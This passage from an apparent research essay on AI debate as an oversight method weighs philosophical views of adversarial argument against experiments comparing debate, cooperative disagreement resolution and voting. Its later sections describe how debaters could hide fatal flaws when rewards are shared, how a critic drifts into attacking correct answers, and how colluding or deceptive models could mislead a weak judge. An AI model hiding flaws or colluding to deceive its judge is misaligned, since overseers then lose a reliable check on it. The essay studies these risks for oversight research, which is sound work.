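Rooney (2010), in *Philosophy, Adversarial Argumentation, and Embattled Reason*, accepts most of this and adds that the language of combat misdescribes what happens in a good argument. If you persuade me to give up a belief, we would normally say that you won and I lost. Yet I am the one who gained, since my new belief is more likely to be true than my old one, while you know no more about the question than you did before. Rooney thinks it more accurate to say that I argued with your evidence than that I argued against you.

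Rooney explains the popularity of war metaphors by a long tradition in which philosophers pictured reason as a man fighting off passion, instinct and the body, all of which they described as feminine. This tradition may explain why philosophers talk this way and why some women find philosophy unwelcoming. But it doesn't bear directly on whether contests lead to the truth, and her point about winning holds without it.

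The point is strongest when both people are there to learn. In AI debate, the judge is supposed to learn, so it doesn't matter that the winner gains no knowledge. But training depends on what the loser gains. A person who loses a good argument gets a reason to think differently. A model that loses in training gets a lower reward, which shows only that it failed to persuade this judge, not whether its claim was false, its explanation was poor or the judge made a mistake.

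### Whether every argument has an opponent

Defenders of adversarial argument reply that critics have confused opposition with hostility. Govier (2021), in *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*, restates a distinction she drew in 1999. Minimal adversariality follows from logic, because anyone who asserts a claim has to reject whatever is inconsistent with it. Ancillary adversariality is the hostility, name-calling and refusal to listen that people often add, and arguers could drop all of it while still opposing each other's claims.

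Govier's original argument had six steps. I hold X, so I think X is correct, so I think not-X is incorrect, so I think people who hold not-X are mistaken. If I argue for X, I argue against not-X, and those people are then my opponents. Rooney objected that a mistaken belief doesn't make its holder an adversary, and that it is easy to slide from opposing a claim to attacking a person. Govier had herself marked the last two steps as questionable, and she now accepts that some of the earlier ones are doubtful too. Someone might argue for X without believing it, just to see how well it can be supported. She still maintains that anyone who seriously tries to support a conclusion has to deal with objections to it. She also replies that opposing a claim is distinct from hostility even though it can lead there, but this doesn't make the slide less likely.

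Aikin defends a modified version of adversariality in *Fallacy Theory, the Negativity Problem, and Minimal Dialectical Adversariality* (2017). As the International Encyclopedia of Ethics explains his view, people argue for cooperative ends but need logical opposition to reach them, and the critic they answer may be imaginary.

Casey (2020), in *Adversariality and Argumentation*, distinguishes two senses of "adversarial": people can have opposed interests, or one side can try to compel or frustrate the other. Two drivers who want the last parking space have opposed interests, but two people who want the truth need not, because one person's having a true belief doesn't stop the other from having it. Casey argues that every attempt to change a belief is adversarial in the second sense, because people can't choose what they believe. Nobody can decide to believe that 5 + 4 = 11, even for a reward,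 and good evidence changes people's minds whether they want it to or not. They may still have agreed to listen, as chess players agree to a game in which they will lose pieces. Attempts to change a belief are adversarial even between allies, and Casey warns that people are especially vulnerable to arguments from those they agree with.

These replies refute the view that good argument could do without opposition, but they don't show that anyone should be rewarded for winning. Casey's distinction makes the difference clear, because the designers of a zero-sum debate add a prize that only one debater can win, whereas both could share the truth. Both debaters are also trying to change the judge's beliefs, so the judge needs protection from each of them.

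### The devil's advocate

*Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality* (Stevens and Cohen, 2020) argues that the dispute has lasted because people use one word for four things. The first three columns of the table follow the paper in substance, with AI debate as the example. The last column applies the distinctions to a critic who is free to agree.

| Sense of "adversarial" | Meaning | Zero-sum AI debate | Critic free to agree |
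|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Arguing mainly to win | Training rewards it | Depends on the reward |
| Stance | Taking a side and defending it | Yes | Only after choosing to object |
| Function | Raising objections and questions | Yes | Yes |
| Effect | Changing beliefs that nobody can change at will | On the judge | On the judge |

They argue that people need the adversarial function because people are bad at finding objections to their own views. People may also need the adversarial stance, because they think harder when they expect to face an opponent. The harm comes from the adversarial attitude when it outweighs the wish to get things right.

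The ideal opponent would therefore attack as hard as possible for the other person's benefit and stop once the objections had been answered. Stevens and Cohen call this an angelic devil's advocate and doubt that many people can play the part. People who argue an assigned side begin to identify with it and worry about looking foolish, while those who stay detached argue half-heartedly and leave everyone too confident in the claim that survived. Rules do not solve the problem either. Courts require lawyers to share evidence, for instance, but some lawyers respond by sending more documents than the other side has the resources to read.

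An AI debater has no reputation to protect and can attack the hundredth argument as thoroughly as the first, but it can still drift in the way that Stevens and Cohen describe. Vanity causes this drift in people. Kenton and colleagues' critic was instructed to be an honest broker, but it drifted because its training rewarded attack.

A devil's advocate may still be worth having where nothing else catches mistakes. Heath, in *Adversarialism in Philosophy*, compares philosophers with surgeons, whom he knows through his wife's work. The surgeons shout and swear at each other, but they ask gentle questions after research talks and criticize the work only later, in the corridor. They explain that a bad study won't be published or that referees will catch the errors. They are much more willing to ask hard questions at meetings that review patients' treatment, where there is no other check.

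Philosophers have no controlled trials or replications, so Heath thinks they depend on colleagues who enjoy proving them wrong. After one talk, he asked a distinguished speaker what a legal right would have to look like to count against the speaker's theory of the Canadian Charter of Rights, and the speaker had never considered the question.

This is a good reason to want critics for AI answers that no program can check. But Heath's example isn't a zero-sum contest. He asked an open question, didn't have to defend the opposite of the speaker's theory, and gained nothing if the audience rejected that theory. Heath also concedes part of Moulton's complaint, since he finds that economists sometimes suggest how to improve a model and philosophers never do.

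### Judging and producing arguments

The defenders also have support from psychology. Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) reviews evidence for a theory he developed with the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to exchange arguments with others. Someone who wants to convince you has little use for arguments against their own view, and can wait for you to object before improving a weak argument. So if the theory is right, people should be biased and lazy when they produce arguments. But listeners lose out if they accept bad arguments or reject good ones, so people should be demanding and fairly objective when they judge what others say.

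A well-known puzzle shows both halves. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, and people who think about it alone mostly find reasons to support that answer. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. When people see an argument for 5 cents, their confidence in 10 doesn't affect how likely they are to change their minds. In a group, one member with the right answer nearly always convinces the others. Mercier reports that discussion also helps with less clear-cut tasks, including forecasting, medical diagnosis and detecting lies, and that it helps children as well as adults.

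The theory predicts that the benefit depends on disagreement. People who disagree examine each other's reasons, and weak ones tend to be dropped, whereas people who already agree pile up unexamined reasons for their shared opinion and may become more extreme. The benefit also depends on replies, because someone who reads an unconvincing message and thinks of an objection that nobody answers may end up more certain than before.

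This supports one part of debate, having a person judge arguments that others have produced, but it gives much weaker support for making the arguers compete. In the successful groups, the same people argue and judge, and the group improves because someone drops a wrong answer. A debater with a fixed side can't do that. Mercier adds that discussion works only if the participants share some incentives, even if only an interest in being right. The two sides of a zero-sum game share none, and only the judge has a reason to care about the truth.

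The puzzle is also easy to check once someone has explained it, because anyone can add 5 cents to $1.05. A judge who can't follow the correct explanation won't benefit in the same way. Mercier notes that classroom discussion mostly spreads and combines ideas that some students already have, and that students need the right concepts first. The evidence applies even less directly to AI judges, because the theory explains a human skill by human evolution and gives no reason to expect that a language model will judge arguments better than it writes them.

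### What changes when the arguers are machines

Two of the complaints largely disappear with AI debaters. Hostility harms human argument by silencing people and driving some of them out of philosophy, but it doesn't make a model quit. Accusations between debaters matter only if they sway the judge. Unequal skill is also easier to deal with, since both debaters can be copies of one model. Even then, the debater defending the truth may have the harder task, if the truth takes longer to explain than the falsehood.

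Moulton's point about isolated claims still applies, because debate deliberately narrows a large question to a small one. In the prime game, the correct total was 172, with 97 primes in the lower half of the range and 75 in the upper half. Suppose Alice gives the right total but says the halves contain 98 and 74. Bob can pick either half, narrow the dispute to a single number and win, although Alice's total was right. Strong players would avoid this mistake, and punishing it teaches Alice to support her answers properly, but the verdict on the total is still wrong. The same thing can happen whenever several claims support a sound conclusion and the judge sees only the one that fails.

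Moulton's point about systems also counts against Shah's suggestion that a debater who knows accepted physics is badly wrong could start with its inconsistencies and explain the replacement later. If she is right, people who are shown only the inconsistencies will usually patch the old theory. The debater would need room to set out the new one, which is difficult in a debate that has already narrowed to a single disputed step.

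The objection that debate rewards winning also applies to AI debate, and it is the hardest to answer. Human arguers usually want to be right as well as to win, and Stevens and Cohen think a mixture of the two motives can be acceptable. A pure zero-sum game rewards only winning. Debate's defenders accept this because they have no reliable way to reward honesty directly, so they depend entirely on the judge to ensure that the debater who is right wins.

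Limiting a debate to two sides can also leave the judge without a good answer to choose. Govier points out that people often treat opposed claims as contradictories, of which exactly one is true, when they are only contraries, which can both be false. "172" and "not 172" are contradictories, but "173" and "174" are contraries. If the correct answer is 172, and Alice says 173 while Bob says 174, each can show that the other is wrong, but a judge who has to name a winner will reward a wrong answer. The same problem arises in the case Mill thought most common, in which each side has part of the truth. A new bus route may have helped commuters and harmed everyone else, so neither "it worked" nor "it failed" is a good answer.

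Part of this problem comes from the experiments rather than from debate itself. Under the original rules, the debaters choose their own answers, so either could say 172, or give the mixed answer about the bus route, and should win. That doesn't help if neither can find the right answer. Using a critic makes the two positions contradictory, since the only question is whether Alice's answer is correct. The judge can then reject 173 without accepting 174. But the critic doesn't have to offer a better answer, so the judge may be left with none.

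Another option is to let the judge reject both answers and split the reward. A debater that then switched to the truth would earn more than half, so debaters have an incentive to switch. But the judge has to recognise that both answers are wrong, which can be much harder than deciding which has the better argument. Elasky and Nakasako suspected after their first experiments that two confident opponents can make a judge think one of them must be right.

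## Cooperative protocols compared with debate

Jiang and colleagues objected that debaters with fixed sides can't concede. To test this objection, they compared debate with disagreement resolution, a protocol in which two models look for the right answer together and either may adopt the other's answer.

### How disagreement resolution works

The protocol draws on mediation and on double crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change one person's mind if it were false and the other's if it were true. Suppose Alice wants her town to build a bypass and Bob doesn't. If both views depend on whether most of the traffic is only passing through, they can measure that instead of arguing about the road.

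The version for AI models has five steps.

1. Two models answer a multiple-choice question separately and give their reasons.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists the points in conflict and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat this until they agree, for at most five turns.
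5. The judge reads both final positions. If the models agree, the judge confirms or rejects their answer. Otherwise, the judge decides which has the better case.

This is looser than double crux because the instructions call for every conflict rather than one claim that would settle the question. In the comparison debates, the same two models argued for five rounds and had to defend their first answers throughout.

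One question was how to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and which of five options was an intermediate result. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. Claude Sonnet 4 found it, but GPT-4o chose 6. In the first turn, each model adopted the other's answer, so they still disagreed. In the second, both switched back. In the third, GPT-4o moved to 3/7 again, while Claude kept it and noted that GPT-4o's solution, 3 × 7 + 3, used only three of the four numbers, and the judge approved the answer.

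Debate also led to the right verdict on this question. GPT-4o insisted that 6 was simpler, and Claude kept pointing out that GPT-4o had never shown a complete solution. A model that is free to concede may give up a correct answer, as Claude did for one turn.

### The results

The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. The two pairs of models were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, all now well behind the best models. Jiang and colleagues kept the 620 cases in which the two models in a pair disagreed and one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, received the same questions as the stronger models but averaged only 19.6% without help.

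The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over the two judges. For "two separate cases", each model argued for its own answer without seeing the other's arguments. The last column shows how often the better model in the pair started with the correct answer.

| Models | Questions | Debate | Two separate cases | Disagreement resolution | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
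| GPT-4o and Claude | GPQA | 57 | 57 | 67 | 60 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | SuperGPQA | 60 | 64 | 65 | 69 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | Humanity's Last Exam | 40 | 57 | 38 | 64 |
| GLM and Kimi | GPQA | 58 | 56 | 76 | 65 |
| GLM and Kimi | SuperGPQA | 44 | 55 | 66 | 68 |
| GLM and Kimi | Humanity's Last Exam | 37 | 53 | 61 | 61 |

Disagreement resolution averaged 62.1% and debate 49.2%. Disagreement resolution was ahead in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, questions and judge, and eight of those leads were statistically significant.

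The advantage depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges by how well they did alone on each set of questions. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn from conflicting arguments that only confuse a weaker one.

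### The theorem about weak judges

Jiang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. A judge too weak to follow either argument chooses between two answers almost at random, and so is right in about half of all debates. In disagreement resolution, the models usually agree and the judge usually accepts, so accuracy depends on how often the models agree on the right answer. They prove that disagreement resolution is better than debate for a sufficiently weak judge if both models are reasonably well calibrated.

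The Brier score β, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, again measures calibration. A model that picks whichever of two answers it considers more likely is at least 50% confident in its choice, so every wrong answer has a squared gap of at least 0.25. Each model can therefore be wrong at most 4β of the time, and both models are right at least 1 − 8β of the time. If β is 0.02, for example, both are right in at least 84% of cases.

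This condition is much stricter than ordinary calibration. A model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its β is 0.21, which is too high for the formula to guarantee anything. The guarantee exceeds 50% only if β is below 0.0625. The experiment can't show that any model was below that threshold, because it counted "high" confidence as 75%, so even a model that was always right and always highly confident would have scored exactly 0.0625.

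In effect, the theorem means that if the models nearly always reach the right answer, a weak judge should let them settle the question. That is true, but the condition assumes most of what oversight is supposed to check.

### Where the accuracy came from

The most surprising result is that judges averaged only 49.2% accuracy with debate. Tossing a coin would have given 50%, so on average five rounds of argument between stronger models didn't help the judges. Accuracy was higher, averaging 57.0%, when the debaters argued their cases separately. Letting them reply to each other lowered accuracy, at least with these untrained debaters and weak judges.

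Disagreement resolution did slightly worse than always trusting the better model in each pair, which would have given 64.6%. A developer could identify the better model by testing both on questions with known answers.

But a further test shows that the models did learn from each other. Jiang and colleagues resampled the questions so that always trusting either model would be right only about half the time. Averaged over the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution reached about 59% accuracy and debate about 42%, with disagreement resolution ahead in 11 of the 12.

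How much the models learned depended on how they responded to a good argument. Jiang and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-4o gave up its answer in 86% of turns when it was right and 87% when it was wrong, so a concession was almost no evidence that its answer had been wrong. For Kimi, the rates were 27% and 48%. This difference may be why disagreement resolution worked better with GLM and Kimi.

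The judge contributed very little. GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the models agreed, and the models failed to agree only 12 times. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude agreed on a wrong answer more often than on the right one, and the judge approved nearly all of these answers too. Jiang and colleagues consider it a strength that the results depend so little on the judge. It is a strength for a user who wants a good answer from honest models, but it leaves a supervisor who doesn't trust the models with almost no check on them.

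Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. They came closest to relaxing this assumption when they told one model to flatter the other and seek quick agreement. This instruction changed the outcome on at most one of 126 questions, but the flattering model wasn't trying to defend a falsehood.

### Agreement can also hide errors

A second comparison suggests that removing competition isn't enough. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of different models look for errors in another model's answers. The pairs competed, sought consensus, or collaborated by adding missing evidence and accepting each other's correct points.

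Models tend to miss different errors, so perfectly combining what two models knew would have removed 18% to 77% of the better one's mistakes. When the models competed, they invented evidence and made overconfident claims. In four of six pairs, they scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model alone, on a measure that penalises missed errors more than false alarms. When the models sought consensus, strong ones gave up correct judgements to agree with weaker ones, and the result was close to the average of the two. Only collaboration did better on average than the better model alone.

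Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that competition can't guarantee any improvement, because debaters who say whatever suits them may give the judge no information. However, they define collaborators as models whose goal is to inform the judge, and they compare the worst equilibrium under competition with the best one under collaboration. The theory explains why honest collaborators would be useful, but it doesn't explain how to produce them.

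### The case for strictly opposed rewards

Kovařík argues in the forum post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that well-meant changes to debate can remove what makes it safe. He sees the purpose of debate as helping a person find flaws in an AI's proposal. Two changes that might improve a human discussion are to penalise both sides when a debate is inconclusive and to reward both when each proposes something good. Either change lets the debaters raise or lower their total reward together, so a debater has to weigh exposing a flaw against protecting that total.

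His example is a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. Suppose Bob would win half the time if he kept quiet, and a win is worth 1. If he speaks up, the judge is confused in 10% of debates, and Bob wins 55% of the rest, or 49.5% of all debates. The value of speaking up depends on what happens after a confused verdict.

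| If the judge is confused | Bob's average reward for speaking up | For keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters split the reward | 0.545 | 0.5 |
| Both get nothing | 0.495 | 0.5 |

Bob reveals the flaw if the debaters split the reward, because the game is still zero-sum, but he does better by hiding it if both get nothing. With these numbers, any debater who already has more than a 45% chance of winning would keep quiet, so the judge would never hear about some fatal flaws.

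Disagreement resolution avoids this problem only because Jiang and colleagues prompted their models rather than training them. A developer training models this way would have to choose a reward. Rewarding both models whenever the judge approved their shared answer would encourage them to tell the same lie, as Irving and colleagues feared. The developer could instead reward both for being right, but only on questions with known answers.

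Kovařík says he is quite uncertain, and he limits the argument to debates that check whether an AI's answer is safe. Shared rewards might suit other purposes, such as helping a judge think. His argument is also about models that single-mindedly pursue their reward, so it doesn't conflict with Jiang and colleagues' results, which come from models that were simply following instructions.

A reader of the post pointed out that two models with opposed rewards can still favor the same outcome if their beliefs differ. Kovařík agreed and gave the example of a man who thinks something is chocolate while someone who hates him thinks it is poison. Both want him to eat it. Kovařík expects this to be rare between copies of one model, which start with the same beliefs.

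Strictly opposed rewards also have a drawback. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to attack correct solutions because it got no reward for conceding. But a cooperative partner may hide flaws, which is usually worse for oversight than exaggerating them, as a critic may do.

### Discussion without a judge

In another line of research, models cooperate to get better answers, with no judge and no assigned sides. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, though it is closer to a discussion. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), three copies of ChatGPT answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own.

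On arithmetic problems, discussion reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single copy. Sometimes the group found the right answer even though every copy started with a wrong one. Du and colleagues noticed that the copies were "agreeable", perhaps because of RLHF, and that instructing them to be more stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers.

Later studies found that most of the benefit comes from having several answers to choose from. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared nine forms of discussion among five copies of a model with a simple vote on the copies' first answers. Across seven sets of questions, one model averaged 72.1% alone, at most 73.8% with discussion, and 76.9% with a vote. The other model's corresponding averages were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

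Choi and colleagues explain this with a proof that treats each copy as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The copy answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, then adds a ball for every answer it receives. If 60% of the balls in each urn have the right colour, then on average 60% of the added balls will too, so the expected share stays at 60% however long the discussion lasts. With two possible answers, a majority vote among five independent copies, taken before any discussion, would be right 68% of the time.

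In a larger test, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) used 23 small open-weight models and let the vote draw on as many answers as the discussion had generated. A single answer was right 80.4% of the time, while discussion averaged 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Discussion also took 1.6 times as long as voting and processed 3.4 times as much text. Copies in discussion corrected a wrong answer about twice as often as they abandoned a right one, nearly always after the first exchange, but asking more times and taking a vote worked just as well.

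Ferreira and colleagues also found that long transcripts exceeded some models' memory limits, leaving the final answers blank. In one comparison, discussion scored 1.8 points below voting before they corrected this, and the two were level afterwards. Studies that don't check for this problem could make discussion look worse than it is.

The evidence is mixed. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that discussion does slightly better than voting on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which discussion can provably beat voting under some conditions.

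Choi and colleagues' proof also assumes that the copies count each other's answers without weighing the reasons, which omits the supposed benefit of discussion. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each copy's own assessment of the arguments. If that assessment favours the truth more than the copy's current belief does, accuracy rises, though by less each round.

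They then trained models to make better assessments by showing each model two of its own solutions to a mathematics problem and rewarding it for a correct final answer. For an eight-billion-parameter model with ordinary training, discussion had been 0.6 percentage points worse than a vote on the first answers. After the new training, it was 4.9 points better (61.6% against 56.7%). Models can therefore learn to benefit from each other's arguments, but this training needed problems whose answers a program could check.

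This matters for debate because any protocol with two models gives the judge a second opinion, which is valuable even if the models never interact. A comparison of protocols therefore has to show what the exchange between the models adds. Jiang and colleagues' two separate cases are a good control for this, but their study didn't include a vote among repeated answers from both models.

### What a fair comparison would need

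As *FindTheFlaws* notes, oversight protocols are meant for models that may be misaligned or deceptive, but the comparisons in this section mostly show how well each protocol works with models that follow instructions. Cooperation has an obvious advantage with such models because it lets them be honest, while debate requires one of them to defend a mistake.

A fairer test would train copies of the same model under both protocols, with the same judge and the same amount of computation. The researchers would need to know the correct answers but not use them to set the rewards. They should compare both protocols with a vote, with the better model alone, and with a single critique, which helped judges in earlier experiments about as much as a full debate.

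The questions should include some on which both models start out wrong. Jiang and colleagues left these out, although agreement is most dangerous there. If both models gave the same wrong answer, they would have no disagreement to resolve, and the judge would see two experts agreeing on it.

The test should also pair an honest model with one trained to deceive. In disagreement resolution, the deceptive model can refuse to concede and wait for its partner to give in. An honest partner that behaved like GPT-4o would usually give in within a turn. In a debate, the honest model can't give in, but the judge has to recognise that it is right, and Jiang and colleagues' judges mostly could not do that.

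*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers put a deliberate saboteur into a cooperative discussion. A saboteur that only follows instructions would be a mild test, as it was in Kenton and colleagues' training runs.

Changes in tone would be poor evidence that a model had been persuaded. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), models discussed opinion questions. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile, but in every set-up more than 90% of their final choices matched their first ones.

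The hardest case is two models that want to deceive the judge together. In disagreement resolution, they only have to give the same answer. In a zero-sum debate, either model could get more reward by exposing the other, so the test would have to continue long enough to see whether one does. If they care more about a shared aim than about the reward, they might never expose each other.
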